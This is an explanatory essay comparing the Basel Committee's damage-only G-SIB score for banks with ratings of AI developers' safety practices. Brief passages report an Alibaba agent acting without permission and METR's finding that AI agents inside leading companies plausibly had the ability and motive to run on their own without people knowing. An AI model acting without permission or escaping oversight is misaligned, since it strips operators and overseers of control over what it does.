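# Ranking banks and AI developers by the damage their failure would cause or by how likely it is

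## How the Basel score ranks banks, and what it leaves out

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is a bank so large and entangled with others that its failure could damage the global financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on international standards, scores the largest banks every year to identify G-SIBs. The score measures the damage a bank's failure would do to others, and the Committee deliberately leaves out how likely the bank is to fail.

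Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models could also do harm far beyond their own shareholders and customers, and a government might want to rank them too. It could count only the potential damage, as the Basel rule does, or it could also count how well each company manages its risks, which two non-profit organisations, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, already grade. The two designs can put the same companies in a different order. No official ranking of AI developers on the Basel model appears to exist, so much of the argument has to draw on banking, where regulators developed the vocabulary long ago.

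### Failure, capital and expected loss

A bank funds most of its loans and investments with deposits and market borrowing. The rest of the money comes from its shareholders and is called capital. If a bank has assets of €100 billion and owes €94 billion, its capital is €6 billion, and losses above €6 billion leave it unable to repay everyone in full. It can fail before losses reach that level if frightened depositors withdraw their money faster than it can sell assets. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other creditors, so a bank with more capital is less likely to fail, other things being equal.

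Lenders describe the risk of a loan with two quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a stated period, usually a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the lender loses if that happens. Multiplying PD, LGD and the amount of the loan together gives the expected loss, the average yearly loss per loan over many similar loans.

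Suppose a bank lends €1 million to a bakery and €1 million to a brewery. The bakery has a probability of default (PD) of 1% and a loss given default (LGD) of 60%, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.60 × €1 million, or €6,000. The brewery has a PD of 5% and an LGD of 20%, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20 × €1 million, or €10,000. A default by the bakery would cost the bank €600,000, three times the €200,000 it would lose if the brewery defaulted. The bank would therefore rank the bakery first by the damage of a default but the brewery first by expected loss.

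The same calculation applies to banks themselves, with the rest of society in the lender's place. Systemic impact is the damage an institution would do to others if it failed. Likelihood of failure is the chance that it fails within a stated period, and expected damage is the product of the two. One difference is that lenders estimate PD from many thousands of past loans, while very large banks fail too rarely to provide a comparable record.

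### Why regulators wanted a list

In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and governments in several countries then spent public money to keep other institutions from failing. The Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a training and research body for bank supervisors, wrote in *The G-SIB framework* (2018) that the failure or near-failure of large international firms in that crisis put the financial system under enormous stress and harmed the wider economy. Regulators concluded that ordinary rules, which treated a giant bank much like a small one, were not enough.

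The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, chapter SCO40 of its rulebook, the Basel Framework, gives two reasons for treating such banks differently. The first is that a bank's decisions affect people who have no part in them. Shareholders collect the profit from a risky strategy and can lose their stake, but they do not bear the harm that a collapse would do to other banks, borrowers and taxpayers. Economists call such harm an externality. The second reason is moral hazard. Creditors who expect a government to rescue a bank have less reason to monitor it, and the bank can then take bigger risks. A bank's importance can therefore make it more likely to get into trouble, as the Committee acknowledged in the chapter's opening paragraph.

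Because the harm crosses borders, the Committee also wanted a minimum standard for all countries. It published its method in 2011 and revised it in 2013 and 2018. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published the resulting list since 2011. The policy for listed banks is meant to make failure less likely, through extra capital, and less harmful, through better plans for rescuing or winding up a bank.

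### How the Committee calculates the score

The Committee uses a sample of banks to represent the world's banking sector. It includes the 75 largest banks, any bank on the previous year's list, and others that national supervisors add. Each bank reports thirteen figures, called indicators, in five categories that each make up 20% of the score.

Each category reflects one way a bank's failure can hurt others. A very large bank's business is hard for competitors to take over quickly. When a bank with many foreign claims and debts fails, its losses spread across countries, whose authorities must then coordinate. Interconnectedness covers contracts with other financial institutions, through which distress can spread. Substitutability covers services, such as payments, that customers cannot easily get elsewhere at short notice. A complex bank takes longer and costs more to wind up.

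To score an indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000. The result is the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. The Committee combines the indicator scores in each category into a category score, then averages the five category scores and rounds to a whole number to get the G-SIB score.

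The Basel Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, lists the sample's total exposures (roughly, everything the banks have lent, invested or promised) as €112,282 billion at the end of 2024. An invented bank with exposures of €2,246 billion would have a 2% share and a size score of 200. If it also held €796 billion of the sample's €26,525 billion in cross-border claims (3%) and €436 billion of the €21,778 billion in cross-border liabilities (2%), it would score 300 and 200 on those two indicators. Its category score would be their average, 250. The table takes the remaining three category scores as given.

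| Category (20% each) | Indicators | Invented bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 200 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Cross-border claims; cross-border liabilities | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities towards other financial institutions; securities outstanding | 130 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients; payments; underwriting of shares and bonds; trading volume | 620, reduced to 500 |
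| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale | 50 |

The substitutability score drops from 620 to 500 because the Committee capped that category at 500 points in 2013. It had found that the category affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting more than it had intended. With the cap, the five scores add up to 1,130 and average 226.

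A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Committee sorts G-SIBs into buckets 100 points wide, and each bucket has a capital surcharge, which is capital the bank must hold on top of the ordinary requirement. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
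| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

The invented bank's 226 points put it in bucket 1. If its risk-weighted assets are €900 billion, its surcharge is €9 billion. Four more points would put it in bucket 2 and raise the surcharge to €13.5 billion, and growth of about €230 billion in total exposures would add those points. Banks near a threshold therefore have a reason to shrink their figures on the reporting date, a practice known as window dressing. The Basel Committee (2026) adopted final amendments against it on 16 October. The fifth bucket is empty now, but its higher surcharge gives the banks below it a reason not to grow into it. If a bank did enter it, the Committee would add a sixth bucket to preserve that incentive, as FSI explained.

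Each score is a share of a total, so a bank's score falls when its competitors grow, even if the bank itself stays the same. The G-SIB score therefore measures a bank's relative importance within the sample, and does not estimate the cost of its failure in euros.

Supervisors may override the score, though the Basel Committee expects them to do so rarely. They can add a bank that scores below the cut-off or propose a different bucket, using documented evidence of something the indicators do not capture, such as a major restructuring. Proposals from a bank's home supervisor face a stricter test if they would lower the bank's requirement, while those from other countries' authorities face a stricter test if they would raise it. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee.

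### The exclusion of likelihood

The score does not depend on how much capital a bank holds, how many of its loans have gone bad, or whether its managers are competent. Two banks with the same values for the thirteen indicators get the same score even if one is close to collapse. The Committee excludes the likelihood of failure as a matter of policy. Paragraph 40.6 of the chapter defines global systemic importance as "the impact that a bank's failure can have on the global financial system" and on the wider economy, "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur". In credit risk terms, the Committee compares the score to loss given default for the whole system rather than to probability of default.

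Supervisors cannot consider how likely a bank is to fail when they use their judgement to override its score. The principles for overrides limit them to the effects of the bank's distress or failure, and also rule out opinions about how good a country's arrangements are for winding up failed banks. A footnote lets national supervisors act on such concerns separately, for instance by imposing a higher surcharge on a G-SIB that has no credible recovery and resolution plan, but this does not change the bank's place in the ranking.

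In the November 2022 list, Credit Suisse was in bucket 1 with its Swiss rival UBS. Four months later, depositors had withdrawn so much money from Credit Suisse that the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. The list did not show which of the two banks was in danger. But it was right about the damage a failure would cause, which is what it was meant to measure, since the authorities evidently thought a disorderly collapse too harmful to allow.

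### The banks on the 2026 list

The FSB released its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). JP Morgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, while bucket 3 has five banks, bucket 2 has seven and bucket 1 has 16. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026, in Chinese) lists the five in bucket 3 as Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. It places Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS in bucket 2, and Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo in bucket 1.

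The list's membership hardly changes, but banks do move between buckets. The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), which had the same members as the 2024 list. In 2026 BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3, which raises its surcharge to 2%, and the Japanese group MUFG dropped to bucket 1, which has a surcharge of 1% (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). The complexity category contributed most to the movement of scores in both 2025 and 2026.

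A bank that moves up has twelve months to raise the additional capital, while a bank that moves down gets its lower requirement immediately. The FSB (2025) also expects listed banks to have total loss-absorbing capacity, meaning capital plus debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares when a bank fails. Listed banks must also plan for how they would be wound up and meet higher supervisory expectations for risk management.

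### Where bank rules do count likelihood

Bank regulators do care how likely a bank is to fail. The score leaves likelihood out, but other parts of the rulebook deal almost entirely with it, and those parts apply to listed and unlisted banks alike.

Risk-weighted assets are the clearest case. Under the simpler version of the Basel rules, a bond from a government with a top credit rating has a weight of 0%, and a loan to a company without a rating generally has a weight of 100%. So €100 billion of these bonds adds nothing to a bank's risk-weighted assets, while €100 billion of these loans adds the full amount. With their supervisor's permission, large banks may instead use a formula that includes their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default (PD). A borrower's PD is different from the chance that the bank itself will default, but the formula links the two by setting capital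 at a level that a year's loan losses should exceed only once in a thousand years.

The surcharge is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The percentage is based on the bank's G-SIB score, which reflects only systemic impact, while risk-weighted assets reflect the riskiness of what the bank owns. Two banks in the same bucket with the same total exposures can therefore face very different capital surcharges, and the one with the riskier assets must hold more extra capital.

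Regulators call minimum requirements of this kind Pillar 1. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* also describes Pillar 2, the supervisory review, in which a supervisor examines an individual bank and can require more capital for risks that the general formulas don't cover.

Stress tests are another way to assess banks' risk of failure. The supervisor invents a severe recession, with high unemployment and falling property prices, and calculates how much capital each bank would have left at the end. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that large American banks could survive a deep recession and keep lending, according to International Banker's *What Do the Fed’s Recent Stress Tests Tell Us* (2026). Stress tests don't give a probability of failure, because there is no agreed probability for the imagined recession, but they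 do show which banks would come closest to failing in it. US regulators use the simulated fall in each bank's capital to set a capital requirement for that bank.

Supervisory ratings cover a bank's conduct in the most depth. American examiners grade banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). These grades are the closest equivalent in banking to the outside ratings of AI developers' safety practice, since both include a judgement of how well a company is run. They differ considerably, though, because bank examiners have legal access to the books, keep the grades confidential, and can check them against decades of failures.

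A bank regulator has a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage and several separate tools for judging which banks are weak. The Basel score was meant to be used alongside such tools. This matters for any proposal to copy the score for AI developers, because most of those tools have no counterpart yet in AI oversight.

### What a ranking of AI developers could be used for

Whether a ranking of AI developers should count how likely failure is depends on what a government would use the ranking for. Failure would also have a broader meaning than it does for a bank, because a developer can be solvent while criminals use its model in an attack or while the model acts against its operators' instructions.

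A regulator could use a ranking to choose which companies to supervise. A regulator with thirty inspectors cannot visit every firm that trains a model, so it sends them to firms under a designation, an official decision that places a named firm under stricter rules. At that stage the regulator may know little about how carefully a company works, because it relies on the inspectors to find out. A ranking could also set how strict a company's duties are, as the buckets do for capital. A company in the wrong bucket would then pay for precautions it does not need or escape those it does. Finally, a government could publish the ranking to inform customers, investors and voters. A hospital choosing a supplier wants to know how likely trouble is with each one, and it could not learn that from a list of the developers whose failure would do the most damage to the world. Published as a single ranking,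 such a list might even mislead readers who took a high place for a sign of bad practice or, as some creditors of large banks once did, for a promise of rescue.

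## What the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings measure

A hospital that wants to know how carefully an AI developer works can already consult two ratings of developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. SaferAI rates developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for identifying and managing severe risks from their models.

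The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings mostly measure AI developers' precautions. Neither gives the chance that a company will fail, although they are the obvious place for a government to look if it wants its ranking of developers to count that chance.

### How the Index produces a grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly by their models' capabilities on a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using research papers, news reports, model cards (developers' descriptions of their models and tests) and a 35-question survey of the companies.

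| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Highest and lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+, F |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety tests, safeguards, incidents, military use | B-, F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published policy on severe risks | B-, F |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+, F |
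| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B, F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | B+, D- |

Some indicators are numerical scores, and others are prose descriptions, such as an account of how a company treats employees who report safety problems. One of the scores comes from HELM AIR, a set of Stanford University tests that compare a model's behaviour with government regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), a sheet for the previous edition of the index, lists scores from 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5, out of 1.

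Seven outside experts, most of them university researchers, grade the companies on this evidence. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that fit the reviewer's expertise. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer can grade Current Harms mainly on test results while another gives more weight to lawsuits over deaths.

Each letter grade corresponds to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers give a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) in one domain, its score for that domain is 2.43. If its other five domain scores add up to 10, its overall score is 12.43 divided by 6, or 2.07. Each domain counts equally, so the four indicators in Existential Safety together carry as much weight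 as the ten in Information Sharing.

Anyone with a bank's thirteen figures and the sample totals can recalculate its G-SIB score, but nobody outside the institute can recalculate an Index score, because it depends on the reviewers' judgement and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether a C means that the whole panel thought a company mediocre or that half thought it good and half bad. However, the reviewers grade against absolute standards, so all nine companies' grades could improve at once, whereas banks' scores can't because they are relative.

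### The scores in summer 2026

No company scored above a C+. The table compares the new scores with those in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

| Company | Grade | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | −0.07 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
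| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not included | |

The top three companies' scores barely changed, although a loss of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+ to a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a framework with more detail on how its models could cause harm. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, and found no procedure linking its safety test results to decisions about releasing a model.

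DeepSeek's scores are harder to interpret. The company scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 1.02 that winter and 0.47 in the latest edition. It had no published safety framework in either 2025 or 2026. The latest edition also added two indicators and a new panel member, so some of the change may come from the grading rather than from DeepSeek's actions. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two companies, or between one company's scores in two editions, is weak evidence of a difference in safety.

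### What the reviewers cannot see

Most of the evidence is public, so the companies decide much of what the reviewers see. The institute acknowledges that it can be hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It cannot verify individual claims and assumes that official reports are true.

The AI Safety Index does not assess spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A regulator estimating the chance of a severe failure would want to know how much companies spend on preventing this.

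Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. The four companies that did not answer have the four lowest overall scores. Their practices may well be worse, but the reviewers also had less information about them. In the governance domain, for instance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

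Comparing developers from different countries is also difficult. American developers tend to make voluntary public commitments, whereas Chinese developers work under binding rules and official standards and publish fewer promises. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce the bias this could cause, but leaves them to decide how much a legal duty should count compared with a voluntary commitment.

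eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly describes the Index as more useful to a buyer such as the hospital for judging how a supplier governs itself than how one of its products will behave in a particular setting.

### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

SaferAI examines much less material than the AI Safety Index, but in much more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions.

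| Dimension | Example of what earns marks | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A process for discovering new kinds of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on how much risk the company will accept | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards against theft and misuse, chosen in advance | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | An executive responsible for risk | 20% | 75% |

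SaferAI gives each framework a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%, and one with an exemplary commitment gets 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, so readers can find the passage behind any score.

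The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a July grading sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria, shows how the weights work. Its decision-making section gives equal weight to four criteria. Anthropic got 25% for naming a person responsible for each risk, 0% for a management risk committee, 75% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 75% for procedures to follow after an incident, for an average of 44%. Decision-making makes up a quarter of the governance score, so it contributed 11 points to Anthropic's 48% for governance and slightly less than 3 points to its overall score.

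In the study of twelve frameworks, Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The others were G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Amazon and Microsoft (18% each), NVIDIA and xAI (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.

The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%. (The paper's results section gives 51% because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis.) Every company in the study could therefore improve a great deal by copying its competitors. The combined framework would still be far from full marks because some criteria had no good example to copy. No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. To address the danger that people lose control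 of an AI system, the frameworks mostly described research plans rather than working safeguards.

Marks are low partly because SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of ones that have had decades to develop their procedures. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. A score of 18% means that a framework falls well short of what an aviation or nuclear regulator might expect, but it doesn't show how much harm the company is likely to cause.

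A framework is also only a set of promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a score can be too low for a company with good internal practices but a brief policy, or too high for one that ignores its own detailed policy. They point to xAI, which had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also don't measure the quality of a commitment, so a company can earn marks for a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

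SaferAI revises its ratings from time to time. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on the ratings SaferAI released in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026. The percentages above come from the study, which scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. They are therefore more useful for understanding the method than for judging the companies today.

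### Likelihood, damage, past harm and openness

Neither organisation groups its indicators by whether they measure the likelihood of a failure or its systemic impact. In a rough sort by main purpose, 23 of the Index's 37 indicators concern the likelihood of failure, three the damage a failure would do, one past harm and ten openness or policy stance. Several fit more than one category, but moving them would not change the overall pattern.

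The 23 likelihood indicators cover precautions and the model behaviour that precautions are supposed to produce. They include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, monitoring of models that a company uses internally, and all four indicators on safety frameworks. Most of SaferAI's criteria also concern likelihood. The indicator on dangerous capabilities gives credit for doing the tests, whatever the results. A company can therefore score well on it even if its tests show that its model would be very useful to someone attacking a power grid, which means the model could do more damage.

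Only three Index indicators are mainly about damage: military use, watermarking and reporting serious incidents to governments. In military use, an error in choosing a target can kill people. Watermarking marks AI output so that others can recognise it, which can limit the spread of a fake after someone has made it. Reporting serious incidents can help governments respond in time, and SaferAI's criterion on incident procedures has a similar purpose.

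Neither rating measures how many people use a developer's models, how many hospitals or banks depend on them, or how much its most capable model could help an attacker. A score modelled on Basel's would need facts like these. A ranking based on either rating alone would therefore omit almost everything the Basel Committee chose to measure and rest mostly on factors it deliberately excluded.

The summer 2026 edition added an indicator for past harm, which records serious incidents and how the company responded. The evidence included lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' suicides, and an incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission, which the reviewers thought Alibaba had handled properly. Past harm depends on how many people use a company's products as well as how careful the company is. If two companies' products are equally safe but one company has a hundred times as many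 users, it will probably face many more lawsuits.

The ten indicators for openness and policy stance make up most of the Information Sharing domain, which counts for a sixth of the overall score. A company gets credit for publishing the standing instructions it gives its models, signing the European Union's code of practice and supporting safety laws. It also gets credit for completing the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

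A rating of safety practice can reasonably include openness, since outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can see. But openness is only indirectly connected to the likelihood of failure. Lobbying against a safety law or signing statements about safety is not a reliable sign of how thoroughly a company tests its models. SaferAI also rates transparency, but it gives no credit for political positions.

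### Why neither rating is a probability

SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is a share of the available marks, not a probability. Anthropic's 2.66 in the Index is an average of letter grades. To convert either score into a likelihood of failure, someone would have to define failure, choose a time period, and measure how often companies with each score fail. Nobody has done this, and there have been too few severe AI failures to do it the way lenders estimate the probability of default. A company with twice another's score therefore can't be assumed to be half as likely to fail.

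The raters cannot get probabilities from the companies either. One of SaferAI's criteria rewards a company for stating the most risk it will accept as severity multiplied by probability, which is how expected damage is calculated. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), another grading sheet from July 2025, xAI got 50% on this criterion and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI got 0%. Stelling and colleagues later found that none of the twelve companies published severity or probability scores for the risks it had identified.

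A more basic problem with using either rating as a stand-in for likelihood is that the ratings compare how well companies manage risk, but not how much risk each has to manage. The chance of an accident depends on both. A careful company that transports explosives may have more serious accidents than a careless one that transports furniture. Similarly, a developer with a weak model and few precautions could be less likely to cause a catastrophe than one with a very powerful model and many precautions. DeepSeek's low score, for example, doesn't take into account that it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies.

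### Evidence that the two ratings share

The four indicators in the Index's Safety Frameworks domain come from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence for them. In the summer 2025 edition, the reviewers' grading sheets listed each company's percentage score on SaferAI's criteria. For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's evidence but left all the scoring to its own panel.

The two ratings are therefore not independent. If both give Anthropic's framework the highest marks, it is partly because both sets of judges asked similar questions about the same document. A government that averaged the two ratings would also count the framework twice, once as a sixth of the Index and once as all of SaferAI's score. The Index's other five domains rely much less on SaferAI's work.

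Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear in both the 2026 Index and SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no framework for SaferAI to score, so they have no score in its study. In the Index, lacking a framework is a reason for a low grade. A regulator combining the ratings would have to decide whether to treat a missing score as a zero.

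### Other comparisons of AI developers

Several other organisations compare developers using different evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent model evaluator METR, describes what twelve companies' frameworks have in common but gives no scores. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored a wider range of company practices but was last updated in September 2025. In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI against recommended risk-management practices, and eWEEK reports that the companies followed them to varying degrees. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a newer tracker that assesses the models themselves. It found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with the worst results coming from models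 whose weights anyone can download.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report was closer to a bank examination. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The Index panel and SaferAI cannot examine unreleased models or their use inside companies from published documents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the report's main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without people knowing. METR did not estimate how likely this was.

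## The case for ranking by damage alone

The case for ranking by damage alone is that a ranking used to decide who must take extra precautions should leave out likelihood even where regulators can estimate it. This goes further than leaving likelihood out of a ranking of AI developers simply because a government lacks usable estimates.

### Making failure rarer where it would do more damage

A capital surcharge makes a bank less likely to fail. Regulators want the largest reduction at the banks whose failure would do the most damage, so the score that determines the surcharge has to measure damage.

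The Federal Reserve turned this reasoning into a formula in 2015, when it adopted a surcharge for American G-SIBs. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, which explains the calculation, compares each G-SIB with a reference bank, a large bank that is not a G-SIB. The surcharge should be high enough to bring the G-SIB's expected damage down to the reference bank's:

G-SIB's likelihood × G-SIB's damage = reference bank's likelihood × reference bank's damage

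If a G-SIB's failure would do four times as much damage as the reference bank's, the G-SIB must be a quarter as likely to fail. Suppose the reference bank has a 0.4% chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost society €100 billion. Its expected damage is €0.4 billion a year. A G-SIB with the same chance of failure and four times the damage has an expected damage of €1.6 billion a year. Enough extra capital to cut its chance of failure to 0.1% would lower its expected damage to €0.4 billion, the same as the reference bank's.

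Suppose the regulator set surcharges by expected damage instead. Once the surcharge worked, both banks would have the same expected damage, and the regulator would have no reason to keep a surcharge on the larger one. Without it, the larger bank could run down its capital until its chance of failure was back at 0.4%, and it would top the next ranking. The regulator could avoid this cycle by estimating how likely each bank would be to fail without a surcharge, but nobody can observe that. A score that measures only damage doesn't change when the surcharge makes failure less likely, so the bank keeps its surcharge for as long as its failure would be unusually harmful.

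### From capital to the chance of failure

To apply the formula, the Federal Reserve needed to know how much extra capital makes a bank four times less likely to fail. It took the fifty largest American bank holding companies in each quarter from 1987 to 2014 and calculated each one's profit or loss over four quarters as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. It then fitted a curve to the worst 5% of the results:

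result = 2.18 × ln(x) − 4.36

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and x is the percentage of cases in which a bank did that badly or worse. According to the curve, a bank loses at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets in about 1.2% of years and at least 7% in about 0.3% of years.

The paper assumes that a bank fails when losses push its capital down to some fixed level. A bank with four percentage points of capital above that level therefore has a 1.2% chance of failing within a year, and a bank with seven points has a 0.3% chance. Three more points of capital make failure four times less likely. Because of the curve's shape, this holds wherever the bank starts, so the Federal Reserve did not have to know the level at which banks fail or how much capital the ordinary rules require. Both drop out of the equation, and what remains is:

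surcharge = 2.18 × ln(G-SIB's damage ÷ reference bank's damage)

Each doubling of the damage adds about 1.5 percentage points to the surcharge. The invented bank with a G-SIB score of 226 would do 1.74 times as much damage as a bank at the cut-off of 130, so its surcharge under the formula is 1.2%, close to the 1.0% for its Basel bucket.

The formula treats any two banks with the same capital ratio as equally likely to fail. If one of them is reckless, its expected damage will be higher than the formula is meant to allow, and supervisors have to correct that with their separate tools for finding weak banks.

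The number 2.18 is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve put it between 1.9 and 2.4, and called even that range a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Very large losses are rare, so the part of the curve that matters most rests on few observations. Government rescues in 2008 kept some losses out of the data, and banks that failed dropped out of the sample before their final losses could be counted. But later reforms have probably made large losses less common. The Federal Reserve could not measure these effects and assumed that they roughly cancel out.

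The formula also simplifies the damage side by assuming that a bank with twice the score would do twice the harm. The paper gives a reason to expect more than that. When a failing bank has to sell its assets quickly, a larger portfolio pushes prices down further and hurts everyone else who owns similar assets. The formula therefore probably sets the surcharge too low for the very largest banks.

### The choice of a reference bank

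The regulator's choice of reference bank, rather than the formula, determines how much expected damage it accepts. The Federal Reserve considered four reference banks. The table shows what each would have meant for JPMorgan Chase, which had the highest scores in 2015. Method 1 is essentially the Basel score, and method 2 is an American variant.

| Reference bank | Method 1: its score | JPMorgan's surcharge | Method 2: its score | JPMorgan's surcharge |
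|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4% | 37 | 6.0–7.7% |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4% | 60 | 5.1–6.5% |
| The highest-scoring US bank that is not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5% | 85 | 4.4–5.7% |
| A bank exactly on the cut-off | 130 | 2.5–3.2% | 100 | 4.1–5.3% |

The range in each cell comes from the statistical uncertainty about the figure 2.18. Under method 1, moving from the last reference bank to the first nearly quadruples the surcharge, which is far more than this uncertainty changes it. The Federal Reserve chose the bank on the cut-off as its reference, which gives the lowest surcharges, and then set its surcharges towards the lower end of the resulting ranges.

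The choice was a judgement about how safe the largest banks ought to be. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that no single way to set a surcharge was widely accepted, and it considered several before judging this one the most appropriate. But the order of the banks is the same whichever reference bank a regulator picks, and the bank with the highest damage score still gets the highest surcharge.

### The dispute over the American surcharge

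An American G-SIB calculates its surcharge under both methods and must meet the higher one. Method 2 replaces the Basel score's substitutability category with a measure of short-term borrowing. It also multiplies each of the bank's other figures by a fixed coefficient, whereas the Basel score divides them by the current total for the world's largest banks. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) fixed the coefficients so that a bank could predict its score without guessing how much its competitors would grow.

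A drawback of fixed coefficients is that a bank's method 2 score rises even when the bank only keeps pace with inflation and economic growth. In a letter about an earlier proposal, the Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest American banks, complained that this had already inflated the surcharge.

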